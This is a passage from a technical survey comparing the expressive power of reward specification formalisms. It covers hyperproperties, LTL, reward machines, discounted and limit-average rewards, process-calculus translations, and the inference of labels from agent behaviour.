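If every pair satisfies this formula, changing the secret inputs alone never changes a reply. In the switch example there are no requests, so the formula requires the two switches to match. Copy fails on the pair 00 and 11. Coin also fails, for example on 00 and 01, so this construction expresses the strict version of SECRECY.

The labels compare the two traces in a pair, so the same labelling works for every system, and any violation is a pair of traces that an engineer can inspect. If we allowed arbitrary labels on pairs, one label could encode any set of pairs. The method would still be informative, because it could express only hyperproperties of the form "every pair of traces is in this set", and many hyperproperties do not have this form.

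The number of copies matters. Clarkson and Schneider consider a system that splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. Suppose each run outputs one share, and the system must not output all k across its runs. With k copies, the requirement is that they do not output k different shares. But k − 1 copies are not enough. If a system has k traces that each output a different share, any k − 1 of them would form an acceptable system on their own, so a requirement on groups of k − 1 traces has to accept every such group. It then accepts the whole system, which outputs all k shares.

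For some hyperproperties, no number of copies is enough. One such property requires a common deadline by which the agent has docked in every trace. Finkbeiner gives this as an example of a property that HyperLTL cannot express. Suppose that for every n, the system has a trace in which the agent first docks at step n. Any k of these traces have a common deadline, so a requirement on k copies has to accept them, but no deadline covers all the system's traces.

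### For every trace there is another

A requirement on k copies also cannot express the original version of SECRECY, which accepts coin and rejects copy. This version requires that for every trace and every other value of the secret, there is a trace with that value and the same visible behaviour. Every group of k traces from copy is also a group of k traces from coin, so any requirement on k copies that accepts coin also accepts copy, whatever k is and whatever labels we use. Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013), in *A temporal logic of security*, had noted that self-composition did not seem able to express requirements that mix "for every" with "there is".

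Encryption relies on this version. Suppose the agent flips a hidden coin, then sets the switch to the secret if the coin lands heads and to its opposite if it lands tails. The switch reveals nothing about the secret, because each position is equally likely for either secret. But two runs with the same flip and different secrets have different switch positions. To find a run with the other secret and the same switch position, we have to choose one with the opposite flip, and a requirement on all pairs cannot express this choice.

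*Verifying Hyperliveness* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2019) turns the choice into a game. One player builds a trace step by step, and the other runs a second copy of the system and tries to match it. If the second player has a winning strategy, the system meets the requirement.

The converse can fail, because the second player does not know the future. Suppose that with secret 0, the agent picks a random bit at step 0 and publishes it at step 1, while with secret 1, it picks the bit at step 1 and publishes it immediately. Either bit can appear with either secret, so the system satisfies SECRECY. But if the first copy has secret 1 and the second has secret 0, the second player has to pick a bit at step 0, before the first copy picks the bit that the second player must match.

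Coenen and colleagues fix this with prophecy variables, which give the second player information about the first player's later moves. In this example, a prophecy variable would reveal at step 0 which bit the first copy will publish. The variable is an anticipating label, but it is harmless because it helps prove that the system meets the requirement without changing what the requirement means.

Mixing the two quantifiers also makes formulas harder to analyse. If a HyperLTL formula uses only "for every trace", an algorithm can decide whether some system satisfies it. Finkbeiner and Hahn (2016) prove in *Deciding Hyperproperties* that no algorithm can do this for formulas of the form "for every trace there is another".

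### Objectives about the policy's probabilities

In reinforcement learning, an objective can also depend on how likely a policy is to produce a given trace. Subramani and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses A or B in the start state and nothing it does afterwards matters, so there are only two trajectories. The objective is to produce the A trajectory with probability at least 0.5, and any further increase makes no difference.

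A reward of 1 for A and 0 for B can express this if the designer applies a wrapper function to the expected return. If the agent chooses A with probability p, the expected return is p, and the wrapper maps it to 1 if p is at least 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. This differs from the wrapped rewards discussed earlier, where the designer applies the function to each trace's return before taking the expected value.

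No function of single trajectories expresses this objective. If f assigns the numbers f(A) and f(B) to the two trajectories, the policy's expected value is

p · f(A) + (1 − p) · f(B)

The policy with p = 1 has to score higher than the one with p = 0, so f(A) must be greater than f(B). But the policies with p = 1 and p = 0.5 have to score the same, so f(A) = ½f(A) + ½f(B), which means f(A) = f(B), a contradiction. The proof assumes nothing about f, so labels that depend on the future or that no program can compute do not help.

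The objective violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option not change which of the two is preferred. Choosing A for certain is better than choosing B for certain. But if we mix each option equally with A, the probabilities of A become 1 and 0.5, and neither mixture is preferred. Subramani and colleagues ask whether this makes such objectives unreasonable, but regulators do set limits of this kind. Sogokon and colleagues cite guidance that bases the acceptable risk of drones on accepted fatality rates in general aviation, measured in deaths per 100,000 flight hours.

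Self-composition, which runs the policy twice independently, adds some expressive power. If a policy chooses between two actions, taking the first with probability p, the chance that both runs choose the same action is p² + (1 − p)². This chance is 1 for a policy that always makes the same choice and smallest at p = 0.5, so it ranks policies by how predictable they are. Subramani and colleagues prove that no function of single trajectories can rank the two deterministic policies equally and above a mixture of them.

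Adding more copies still cannot express the threshold of 0.5 exactly. The expected value of any function of k independent runs is a polynomial in p of degree at most k. The objective requires this expected value to be constant for p between 0.5 and 1, but a polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so it cannot change at 0.5. More copies can approximate the threshold. With 101 runs, the chance that most of them choose A is about 98% for p = 0.6 and 2% for p = 0.4.

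Some objectives depend on more than the probabilities of traces. In another example from Subramani and colleagues, two policies never leave the start state, but would choose different actions in a second state if they ever reached it. Both always produce the same trace, so no hyperproperty and no number of copies can distinguish them, but a function that takes the policy itself as input can. For example, a designer might want a robot's policy to choose the right actions in a fire, even if there never is one.

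### The policy's code in the state

Suppose the initial state contains the text of the agent's program, perhaps on a disk in the room. Let "ok" be true at step 0 if this program chooses A with probability at least 0.5.

This label passes every test so far. It is non-anticipating because it reads only the initial state. If the program always finishes making its choice, an algorithm can compute the label by trying every sequence of coin flips the program might use. The label is observation-measurable if the disk is readable. It is also a function of the trace alone, since the text is part of the trace.

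The threshold objective is now a trace requirement. The impossibility proof used the same two trajectories for every policy, but policies with different programs no longer share trajectories. We can therefore let f be 1 on every trajectory that starts with an acceptable program and 0 on all others. A policy's expected value is then 1 if its program is acceptable and 0 otherwise, as the objective requires.

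SECRECY becomes a trace requirement in the same way. Clarkson and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide whether a finite-state system satisfies a given HyperLTL formula. If the program and its environment together form such a system, we can compute a label by running this algorithm on the program's text. A label can also depend on what the program would do in a fire.

Clarkson and Schneider use a milder version of this encoding to represent probabilistic systems as sets of traces. For example, each state can record the probability of moving from it to every other state. In the A-or-B environment, the start state then records p, which is enough for the threshold objective. That record is not enough for probabilistic noninterference if the secret is part of the initial state, because a trace with secret 0 records only what the agent does when the secret is 0. We still have to compare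 it with a trace that has secret 1.

The encoding works even if the environment is limited to finitely many states. Although p can take infinitely many values, the initial state needs only one extra bit, which records whether p is at least 0.5.

To prevent this, the comparison must use an environment whose states, initial probabilities and transition probabilities are the same for every policy. The usual definition of a Markov decision process already requires this. Policies with p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 then have the same possible traces, so no label that is a function of the trace can show which of them the agent is using.

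The condition allows a disk with a program on it, provided that the disk's contents don't limit which policies an agent can follow. The label "ok" then describes only the text on the disk, so an agent that always chooses B would pass if the disk happened to contain an acceptable program.

One objection is that real agents can be part of the state they act on. A robot's program is stored on hardware in the same room as the robot, and its contents cause the robot's behaviour. An environment where the stored program and the behaviour vary independently may not describe any real situation. Leaving the program out of the state also excludes some ordinary requirements. For example, "The agent never deletes its own logging code" is a trace requirement of the form G p only if the state includes the code.

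A designer who includes the agent's code in the state could treat the hardware that runs it as the only policy, so that choosing a program means choosing an initial state. The threshold objective and SECRECY are trace requirements in this model, but not in one where the policy is separate from the state. The theorem of Subramani and colleagues is still true, because it needs only one environment in which the two formalisms differ. But anyone who applies it to an agent that can read or change its own program first has to decide which parts of the agent belong to the state.

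## Labels reused across requirements, and the cost of computing them

A delivery robot usually has many tasks, and its designer would like to describe them all with the same labels. Most of the restrictions so far apply to each label separately, so the designer can still invent a new label for every requirement. We could instead restrict the vocabulary as a whole, either by requiring a single labelling to serve many requirements and environments, or by counting the computation needed to produce the labels as part of the specification.

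Concurrency theorists, who study programs that run in parallel and exchange messages, have faced a similar problem for decades. They have designed many small languages for such programs, called process calculi, and compare them by translating one into another. If any function from programs to programs counted as a translation, every language would translate into every other, so they need conditions on translations, just as we need conditions on labels.

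### Full abstraction

For about twenty years, the most popular condition was full abstraction. Suppose each language has an equivalence, which determines when two programs behave alike. Write ~ for the source language's equivalence and ≈ for the target's. A translation T is fully abstract if, for all source programs P and Q,

P ~ Q exactly when T(P) ≈ T(Q)

The existence of a fully abstract translation is a very weak test of expressive power. *Full abstraction for expressiveness* (Gorla and Nestmann, 2014) cites Joachim Parrow's theorem that, for fixed equivalences, such a translation exists if and only if the target language has at least as many equivalence classes as the source. A fully abstract translation sends inequivalent programs to inequivalent programs, so the target needs enough classes. Conversely, if it has enough, we can assign each source class its own target class and translate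 every program to some member of that class, without relating what the program does to what its translation does.

Most languages have countably infinitely many classes, so each has a fully abstract translation into any other. (Reward machines with arbitrary real rewards have uncountably many, so they have no such translation into LTL.) For example, there is a fully abstract translation from Turing machines to finite automata. It goes through a list of all Turing machines and gives each one the next automaton from a list in which no two automata are equivalent. If a machine is equivalent to an earlier one, it gets that machine's automaton instead. No algorithm can carry out this translation, because comparing the resulting automata would decide whether two Turing machines are equivalent. Gorla and Nestmann therefore suggest that requiring translations to be computable may help. They add that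 a computable example of an empty translation would be more interesting.

LTL provides one. An algorithm can decide whether two LTL formulas are equivalent, so we can go through the formulas in order and translate each new one to the next item on the list

dock, X dock, X X dock, X X X dock, …

No two formulas on this list are equivalent, so the translation is fully abstract as well as computable. But it turns ENDLESS DOCKING into a requirement to dock at one particular step.

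Full abstraction is even easier to achieve if we can also choose the source equivalence. *Theory FullAbstraction* in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of computer-checked mathematics, proves that for any translation and any target equivalence, some source relation makes the translation fully abstract. That relation holds between two source programs exactly when their translations are equivalent.

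The condition also rejects good translations. In Robin Milner's translation, a process that would send two names in one message instead sends a private channel and then sends the names along it one at a time. Concurrency theorists widely accept this translation, but it is not fully abstract. An outside process can receive the private channel and never receive the names, which blocks the sender halfway through. This can distinguish two senders that were equivalent in the original language.

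### Conditions that exclude empty translations

Van Glabbeek's central requirement in *A Theory of Encodings and Expressiveness* (2018) is that a program behave like its translation, which full abstraction does not require. He fixes one equivalence that applies to both languages, and roughly speaking, a translation is valid if every program is equivalent to its translation. For programs with variables, this must remain true when we fill the variables with equivalent values.

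The result of the comparison then depends entirely on the equivalence. Van Glabbeek notes that all languages are equally expressive under the equivalence that relates every program to every other. Researchers can define this equivalence by accident. Milner and Davide Sangiorgi studied an equivalence that compares only the internal steps of programs. The version that ignores the number of steps and must hold in every context related all programs, so they had to add something observable to the definition.

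Daniele Gorla proposed a different approach, with five criteria for a good translation:

- **Compositionality:** the translation of a compound program combines the translations of its parts in a fixed way.
- **Name invariance:** renaming the channels in a program only renames the corresponding channels in its translation.
- **Operational correspondence:** the translation can imitate every computation of the program, and everything it does is part of such an imitation.
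- **Divergence reflection:** the translation can run forever only if the program can.
- **Success sensitiveness:** the translation can reach a special success state exactly when the program can.

Van Glabbeek, Goltz and colleagues (2019) say in *Stronger Validity Criteria for Encoding Synchrony* that these criteria have become a standard definition. But Peters (2019), in *Comparing Process Calculi Using Encodings*, finds no agreement on which criteria make a translation meaningful, and warns that results based on different criteria are often impossible to compare.

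### What carries over to labels

Operational correspondence and divergence reflection are about running programs, so they have no obvious counterpart for formulas. Success sensitiveness resembles a condition we already have, that a formula must hold for exactly the right traces. Compositionality and name invariance also apply to formulas, and compositionality is surprisingly powerful.

Consider translating LTL into a language that has X, "not", "and", "or" and any labels at all, including labels that depend on the future. Without further conditions this is trivial, because we can translate each formula φ to a label that means "φ holds". Suppose instead that we have to translate part by part, and that each formula must have the same truth value as its translation at every step of every trace. There is then a fixed template C such that, for every φ,

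T(F φ) = C[T(φ)]

The template may contain labels of its own, but they are the same for every φ. If the template contains n occurrences of X, its value at step 0 depends only on those labels and on the values of T(φ) from step 0 to step n.

Take a trace where the agent docks only at step n + 1. The formulas "dock" and "dock ∧ ¬dock" are both false from step 0 to step n, and so are their translations. The template therefore gives F dock and F(dock ∧ ¬dock) the same value at step 0. But the first is true and the second is false, so no such template exists. (Gorla allows the template to depend on which names occur in φ. The proof still works because both formulas contain only the name "dock".)

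So F remains more expressive than X even with arbitrary labels, as long as we translate formulas part by part. The trick with the label "ok" needs a new label for each formula, which a fixed template cannot provide.

Name invariance requires the labelling code to treat all base labels alike. If "done" means that the agent collected coffee before visiting the office, the same code must also produce a label for collecting mail before visiting the laboratory. Gorla lets a translation replace each name with several names, as long as every name gets the same number of replacements and no two names share one. For labels, this would allow each base label x to have a second label, "x so far", which becomes true when x first does and stays true. A two-state automaton can compute it for any x. The number of labels then depends on the number of base labels, not the number of requirements.

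We can also require uniformity, meaning that one labelling must serve every requirement in the comparison and the same code must work in every environment. Translations between process calculi are already uniform, because a single function has to translate every program. Uniformity may be too strict for labels, since some new tasks need new labels.

### Counting the labels as part of the specification

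A milder restriction allows new labels but includes the automata that compute them when measuring the size of a specification. The combined size is the total size of these automata plus the total size of the formulas or machines that use the labels. For automata and reward machines, size is the number of states. Labels without memory need one automaton with a single state.

ORDERED DELIVERY can be extended to a route with n stops. The agent must visit all of them, with its first visits in the given order, and it cannot be at two stops at once. A reward machine for this task needs n + 1 states: one for each number of stops completed from 0 to n − 1, and one end state reached on success or failure. For two stops, this is the three-state machine described earlier.

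The labels and the machine need n + 2 states in total whether the memory is in the machine or in the labels, which is 5 states for three stops and 12 for ten. If the memory is in the machine, the machine needs n + 1 states and the labels need 1. If the memory is in the labels, an automaton with n + 1 states computes the label "done", which is true at the step when the agent completes the route, and a one-state machine gives a reward of 1 whenever "done" is true.

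The same holds for any reward machine. A machine with N states has a combined cost of N + 1 when its labels have no memory, and moving all its memory into the labels leaves that total unchanged. Combined cost therefore does not distinguish reward machines from Markov rewards on a single task.

It does favour labels that several tasks can share. For each stop, let a two-state automaton compute the label "visited", which is true from the agent's first visit to that stop onwards. The machine for any route then needs only two states. It starts in a working state, moves to the end state without a reward if the agent visits a stop too early, and moves there with a reward of 1 when the agent completes the route. For m routes among the same n stops, the total is 2n + 2m:

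| Stops | Routes | Memory in the machines | A label "done" for each route | Shared "visited" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| 3 | 6 | 25 | 30 | 18 |
| 10 | 20 | 221 | 240 | 60 |

For a single route, the shared labels take the most computation. With three or more routes they take the least, whether there are three stops or ten. The label "done" never takes less computation than putting the memory in the machine, because no other route can use it.

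Shared labels can reduce the total number of states even for a single task if the order of its steps does not matter. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 once it has visited ten stops in any order. A reward machine over the base labels needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states to track which stops the agent has visited. With the "visited" labels, the total is only 22, but this counts the ten small automata that compute the labels separately. If we merged them into one automaton, it would have 1,024 states too, so the definition of cost has to specify which way to count.

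Formulas raise another problem with units. The route with n stops s₁, …, sₙ has the LTL formula

(¬s₂ U s₁) ∧ (¬s₃ U s₂) ∧ … ∧ (¬sₙ U sₙ₋₁) ∧ F sₙ

Without parentheses, this formula has 5n − 3 symbols, or 12 for three stops and 47 for ten. The formula F done has two. If we add the number of symbols to the number of states, moving the memory of the ten-stop route into the label reduces the total from 48 to 13. But a state takes more than one symbol to write down. A table like the one for ORDERED DELIVERY, with a row for every transition that changes the state, would have six rows for three stops and 55 for ten. The label's automaton is therefore no shorter than the formula it replaces. Comparing formulas with machines requires a common unit, such as the number of bits or lines of code.

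### Formulas in place of labels

Krug and Neider complain that a labelling function has to be generic enough to support a variety of tasks in one environment, yet specific enough to provide exactly the labels that a given task needs. The designer has to either keep extending it or anticipate every possible task. For example, the "visited" labels work for any route among the ten stops but don't help with a speed limit.

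Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines need no labelling function. Each transition has a guard, a formula about the environment's current state, such as 2 ≤ x < 3. Their guards use linear arithmetic, which allows adding state variables and multiplying them by constants, but not multiplying one variable by another. A guard can therefore describe a rectangle exactly, but can only approximate a disc with a polygon. Guards depend only on the current state, so the machine's own states must record any relevant history, and a reader can see the whole specification in one place.

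Weichao Zhou and Wenchao Li earlier used the same name for a design whose guards and rewards can depend on the entire trajectory so far. Krug and Neider remark that, in theory, this design does not need its machine if it has suitable reward functions. The machine becomes unnecessary in the same way when labels can depend on the whole history, and restricting guards to the current state prevents this.

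The guards add no expressive power to reward machines whose labels can be arbitrary functions of the state. If we replace each guard with a label and move its formula into the labelling function, we get an ordinary reward machine. In the experiments, learners using the two kinds of machine got identical results with the same random seed. One task was to visit two inner offices in order and then return to the start, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. Both learners reached the best possible score in a discrete version of the building, while ordinary Q-learning, which uses only the current state, did much worse. In a continuous version, a neural network that saw the last 100 states also did much worse.

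Krug and Neider's other algorithm learns the machine too. It starts with a one-state machine and collects every run in which the machine predicts the wrong rewards. A solver then finds a machine with as few states as possible that fits all these runs. The user provides the guards in one version, and in another provides only a template, such as "each state variable lies in some interval", and the solver fills in the numbers.

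The template partly resolves the complaint about labelling functions, since the experiments used the same kind of box for every task and only the numbers were specific. With both versions, agents reached the best possible score in the discrete building. They did well but not optimally in continuous environments, such as one where a car has to climb the right-hand hill, nearly stop in the valley and then climb the left-hand hill. The templates still limit what the algorithm can learn. Krug and Neider prove that it eventually finds a machine with the right rewards, provided the templates can express the true guards and the agent observes every sequence of states infinitely often.

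### Inferring labels from behaviour

If we infer the labels from an agent's behaviour, we can ask how much of the vocabulary a task determines. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, first studied the case where the labels are known but the reward machine is not. They assume that the agent maximises its rewards plus a bonus for randomness, which makes the optimal policy unique, and that an observer knows how likely the agent is to take each action after each sequence of labels.

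This identifies the machine only up to policy-equivalence. Two machines are policy-equivalent if they lead to the same action probabilities after every sequence of labels that the environment allows. For example, adding a constant to every reward gives a policy-equivalent machine. The observer also learns nothing about transitions that the environment never triggers, so two machines that are equivalent in one building can require different behaviour in another.

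In the April 2026 work, Shehab and colleagues also infer the labels, from sequences of raw states. They again recover the answer only up to policy-equivalence, now for a machine and its labelling together. In one experiment, an agent patrols four rooms in a fixed order on a 4 × 4 grid. Histories of up to nine states left 36 solutions, which differed only in how they named the machine's states (six ways) and the labels (six ways). All 36 grouped the cells into rooms correctly. Their general bound, |S|u², would have required histories of up to 16 × 4² = 256 states.

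Nine states produced 414 million pairs of histories that must lead to different machine states, and storing these pairs took about 25 gigabytes. A second algorithm looks for pairs of histories that half of the remaining solutions assign to the same machine state and half assign to different ones. If the agent acts differently after the two histories, the algorithm discards the solutions that assign them to the same state. This algorithm needed only 292,000 pairs and about half the time. With the larger of two sample sizes, it narrowed the solutions down to the correct 36 in 96.6% of trials.

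The solutions differed only in the names of the labels because the solver was limited to four. With a fifth, it could have given some cells of a room a separate label with the same transitions as the rest of the room, and fitted the data equally well. Shehab and colleagues note that one label per environment state is always enough, so without a limit the solver could give every cell its own label. Penalizing extra labels therefore helps to determine what the labels are.

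The inferred labels also depend on the task. In a second experiment on a 4 × 4 grid, the agent carries goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point and avoids a danger zone. The solver gave each of these three areas its own label and gave all remaining cells a fourth. If both tasks took place on the same grid, a shared labelling would have to separate any two cells that either task separates. Behaviour on one task provides only the labels for that task, so inferring a reusable vocabulary requires observing behaviour on several tasks.

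## Which comparisons between reward formalisms survive

Most published comparisons fix one kind of label, usually a function of a single transition, and prove that one formalism can express something another cannot. We can test such a result by giving both formalisms richer labels and checking whether the difference remains.

### Ranking policies in every environment

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms and settle all 289 ordered pairs, counting each formalism paired with itself. For a positive result, one formalism has to match the other's rankings of policies in every finite environment, so one ranking it cannot match in one environment is enough for a negative result.

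They rank all policies rather than identifying only the best one, partly because training often fails to find the best policy, and a ranking still gives the agent useful guidance when that happens. The policies are stationary, meaning that their action probabilities depend only on the current state. Their negative results also hold for policies with memory, because any ranking that includes policies with memory also ranks the stationary ones.

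An LTL formula scores a policy by the probability that the policy's trace satisfies the formula. The formula's atomic propositions are transitions. The reward machines are the general kind and also read transitions directly, so neither formalism can observe more than the other. Under these conditions, LTL, reward machines and limit-average rewards can each express a ranking of policies that the other two cannot.

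### Small changes to a policy

In the example that separates LTL from reward machines, an agent is in a room. At each step it either stays or leaves for good, and each policy leaves with a fixed probability α. The formula G room is satisfied with probability 1 if α = 0 and probability 0 otherwise, because for any α > 0 the agent almost surely leaves eventually. The formula therefore ranks the policy that never leaves above all the others, which tie.

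No discounted reward machine gives this ranking, because expected return varies continuously with α. If all policies with α > 0 have the same expected return, the policy with α = 0 must have it too.

The requirement "never leave" is not itself out of reach. A Markov reward of −1 for leaving expresses it as a trace requirement, since the acceptable traces are exactly those with a return of at least 0. But the expected return is

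−α / (1 − γ(1 − α))

With a discount of 0.99, this is −1 for α = 1, about −0.50 for α = 0.01 and about −0.01 for α = 0.0001. Under the reward, a policy that rarely leaves ranks above one that leaves at once, while under the formula both score 0. The reward's ranking may well be better for training.

ENDLESS DOCKING fails under both conventions. If the agent docks with probability α at each step, it docks infinitely often with probability 1 when α > 0 and probability 0 when α = 0, so the continuity argument applies again. We also already know that no threshold on the return works.

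The continuity argument works for any bounded rewards that depend only on the prefix. There are finitely many prefixes of each length, so the expected reward at step t is a polynomial in α. Discounting makes the later steps negligible uniformly in α. The separation therefore holds under every non-anticipating labelling, even an uncomputable one.

This difference disappears if labels can depend on the whole trace, because a one-state machine can then give reward for the label "ok". It also disappears if labels can depend on the policy. For example, the label "likely" could be true when G room has conditional probability at least 1/2 under the agent's policy. A reward of 1 whenever "likely" is true then gives a return of 1/(1 − γ) for α = 0 and 0 for every other α.

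### Exactly what discounted rewards can express

We can say precisely which functions on traces are discounted returns when labels may depend on anything in the past. Fix a discount γ between 0 and 1. A function f that gives each trace a number is a discounted sum of bounded, history-dependent rewards if and only if there is a constant C such that

|f(τ) − f(τ′)| ≤ C γⁿ

whenever the traces τ and τ′ agree for their first n steps.

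One direction has a short proof. Two traces that agree for n steps receive the same rewards during those steps. If all rewards are between −M and M, the rewards at each later step differ by at most 2M, so the returns differ by at most 2Mγⁿ/(1 − γ).

For the other direction, suppose f satisfies the inequality. For each prefix, choose one trace that continues it. Let vₙ be the value of f on the trace chosen for the first n steps, and let the reward at step t be

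rₜ = (vₜ₊₁ − vₜ) / γᵗ

The traces chosen for vₜ and vₜ₊₁ agree for t steps, so rₜ is between −C and C. The discounted sum of the first n rewards is vₙ − v₀, because the intermediate terms cancel. As n grows, vₙ tends to f(τ), since the trace chosen for vₙ agrees with τ for n steps. Adding the constant v₀ to the reward at step 0 gives a return of f(τ).

These rewards can take infinitely many values, but a reward machine with finitely many labels can give only finitely many. Rounding to whole numbers solves this if each rounding error is carried forward. At each step, the machine gives the whole number nearest to a target, which is the original reward for that step plus the previous rounding error divided by γ. The rounding error is at most 1/2 in size, so the target never exceeds C + 1/(2γ) in size, and only finitely many whole numbers are needed. After n steps, the error in the return is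 at most γⁿ/(2γ), which tends to 0. A one-state reward machine with finitely many non-anticipating labels can therefore produce every function that satisfies the inequality.

ENDLESS DOCKING, written as a function with values 1 and 0, does not satisfy this condition. For any n, two traces can agree for n steps and still differ in value by 1, but Cγⁿ is below 1 when n is large.

The inequality also shows that the discount limits expressive power. Let f be the return from a reward of 1 for each docking step, with discount 0.9. If two traces differ only in whether they dock at step n, their values differ by 0.9ⁿ, and no constant multiple of 0.5ⁿ bounds this difference for all n. Rewards with discount 0.5 therefore cannot reproduce f, although rewards with discount 0.9 can reproduce every return with discount 0.5.

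*Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) calls a function on traces safe if, for every false claim of the form "the value is at least v", some finite prefix of the trace refutes it. Discounted returns pass this test and the corresponding test for "at most v". The long-run average response time of a server, taken as a lower limit, fails both, because no finite prefix refutes any claim of either form.

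### Three policies in strict order

LTL also cannot express some policy orderings that rewards can. In an environment with one state and three actions, a reward of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C ranks "always A" above "always B" above "always C". Each of these policies produces one trace with certainty, so any LTL formula has probability 0 or 1 under each, and at least two of the three policies tie.

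This separation follows from the earlier point that a formula has only two grades, so it holds for any labels, including labels that depend on the future or the policy. It is the most robust separation discussed here, but also the least surprising. It disappears if we compare only which trace requirements the languages express, because a trace requirement also has two grades.

Randomness also removes it. Suppose the environment includes a fair coin, flipped before the agent acts. The formula

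A ∨ (B ∧ heads)

then has probability 1, 1/2 and 0 under the three policies. Subramani and colleagues require a match in every environment, so the environment without a coin is enough for their result. A designer who is free to add a coin does not face the limitation. Giving weights to formulas works as well, for example 2 for G A and 1 for G B.

### Early events and long-run averages

Limit-average rewards score a policy by its long-run expected reward per step. In the example from Subramani and colleagues, an agent can go through state A or state B to reach a final state, where it remains. The long-run average depends only on the reward in the final state, so the two routes tie. The formula F A ranks the route through A higher, as does a discounted reward of 1 for entering A.

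Remembering one bit separates the two cases. If the label "came through A" becomes true when A is visited and stays true, a reward of 1 whenever the label is true gives an average of 1 with a visit to A and 0 without one.

For stationary policies, finite-memory labels let limit averages reproduce every LTL formula. Such a policy turns the environment into a finite Markov chain, so the labelling code can use the monitor Fischer describes, whose verdict is almost surely correct from some step on. In a given finite environment, the monitor needs only finite memory, because there are finitely many possible records of which states and transitions have occurred. If the reward is 1 when the verdict is true and 0 otherwise, the expected average reward equals the probability that the formula holds.

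Allowing more labels makes the difference reappear. Suppose a policy sets the probability θ that a device works at each step. With the non-anticipating label "steady" from the discussion of Cover's intervals, the formula FG steady has probability 1 if θ is rational and 0 if it is irrational. A limit-average reward with the same ranking would need one value for all rational θ and a lower one for all irrational θ. But if rewards depend only on the past, the expected average over the first N steps is a polynomial in θ. The long-run value is then a limit of continuous functions, and by a theorem of Baire such a limit must be continuous at some point, whereas the function this ranking requires is continuous nowhere. Dropping the memory limit therefore lets LTL express a ranking that limit-average rewards still cannot.

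The comparison with discounted rewards shows the opposite pattern. Suppose the agent waits in a hall and can leave by a left or a right door, after which nothing changes. With a discounted reward of 1 for leaving by the left door, leaving after t steps is worth γᵗ. If policies can count steps, this reward strictly ranks infinitely many of them. With finite-memory labels, the long-run average after the exit depends only on the door taken and the memory state at that moment, so only finitely many averages are possible.

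The same is true of stationary policies. Let p be the probability of staying at each step and q the probability of leaving by the left door, so the expected return is q/(1 − γp). If a limit-average reward gives the same ranking, its expected average must be an increasing function h of this return. For fixed p, the expected average is affine in q, so h must be affine too. Comparing the coefficients of pᵗ then shows that the average for leaving left after t steps must exceed the average for leaving right by a fixed multiple of γᵗ. This again requires infinitely many different averages.

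If labels may use unlimited memory, the designer can set the reward at each step to the agent's discounted total so far. These rewards converge to the return, so their average does too. Two reward values are enough if the designer gives the high one whenever the running average is below the current total and the low one otherwise.

### Adding memory to Markov rewards

The gap between Markov rewards and reward machines is easiest to see in an environment with two actions, A and B, that alternates between two states, X and Y, and starts in either with probability 1/2. AB denotes the policy that takes A in X and B in Y, and AA, BA and BB are defined the same way. The task is to rank AB and BA equally, above AA and BB, which also tie.

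A policy's expected return under a Markov reward is the sum of one contribution from each state. The four returns therefore satisfy

J(AB) + J(BA) = J(AA) + J(BB)

so AB and BA cannot both score higher than AA and BB. A reward machine can remember the last action and give a reward whenever the next one is different. By the earlier result on finite-memory labels, a Markov reward can do the same with a label "changed".

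Subramani and colleagues adapted this example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues. That paper considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. Policies are deterministic, and rewards can depend on the state, action and next state but not on the history. For each kind of task, some environment has a task that no such reward expresses.

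These tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the fraction of expressible ones fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their polynomial-time algorithms find a suitable reward function or establish that none exists. Abel and colleagues suggest treating a failure as a sign that the state representation may be insufficient, which is sensible because the result holds the state space fixed.

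But memory does not solve all their examples. In one, the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable policy just in its action at a state the agent never reaches, so again no label computed from the trace can distinguish them.

Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Checking this on a trace requires remembering only the previous direction. But Abel and colleagues define the task as a set of exactly four policies, one for each direction. If moves are deterministic and the start is fixed, a policy that moves right along the starting row and up everywhere else produces the same trace as "always right". This policy is not in the set, but it must receive the same return. The task therefore combines a need for memory with a constraint on what the policy does in cells the agent never visits.

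Once labels can use finite memory, the only remaining obstacle in a deterministic environment with a fixed start is that different policies can produce identical traces. Two deterministic stationary policies follow the same path until they reach a state where they choose different actions. In an environment with n states, they reach such a state within n steps or never, because the path starts to repeat by then. An automaton that stores the first n steps can therefore identify the trace, and a reward at the next step can give that trace any value the designer wants.

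The result here also depends on the convention for scoring acceptable policies. Suppose AA, AB and BA are acceptable and only BB is not. If all acceptable policies must have the same return, then by the equation above BB must have that return too. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser condition, which only requires acceptable policies to score higher than unacceptable ones. Giving A a higher reward than B in both states satisfies it.

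### Counting, and counting far enough

A similar equation separates counting machines from ordinary reward machines when policies can count steps. Consider policies that borrow i tools during the first N steps, then return j tools, ring the bell once and do nothing more. A counting machine that gives a reward of 1 if i = j ranks all the policies with matching numbers above all the others, which tie. As before, a reward machine with N states must be in the same state after N steps for two different values of i, say i and k. Writing J(i, j) for the return, we get

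J(i, i) + J(k, k) = J(i, k) + J(k, i)

because the rewards before step N depend only on what the agent borrowed, and the rewards afterwards depend only on the shared machine state and on what it returned. The required ranking is impossible. Finite-memory labels do not change this, but a label that counts without limit does.

The difference also disappears if an approximate return is good enough. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the rewards after the first 66 steps add less than 0.01 to the return. If the agent borrows or returns at most one tool per step, an ordinary reward machine that counts up to 66 gives the same rewards as the counting machine for those steps, so the returns differ by less than 0.01 on every trace. Policies that tie exactly under the counting machine may still get different returns under the ordinary one.

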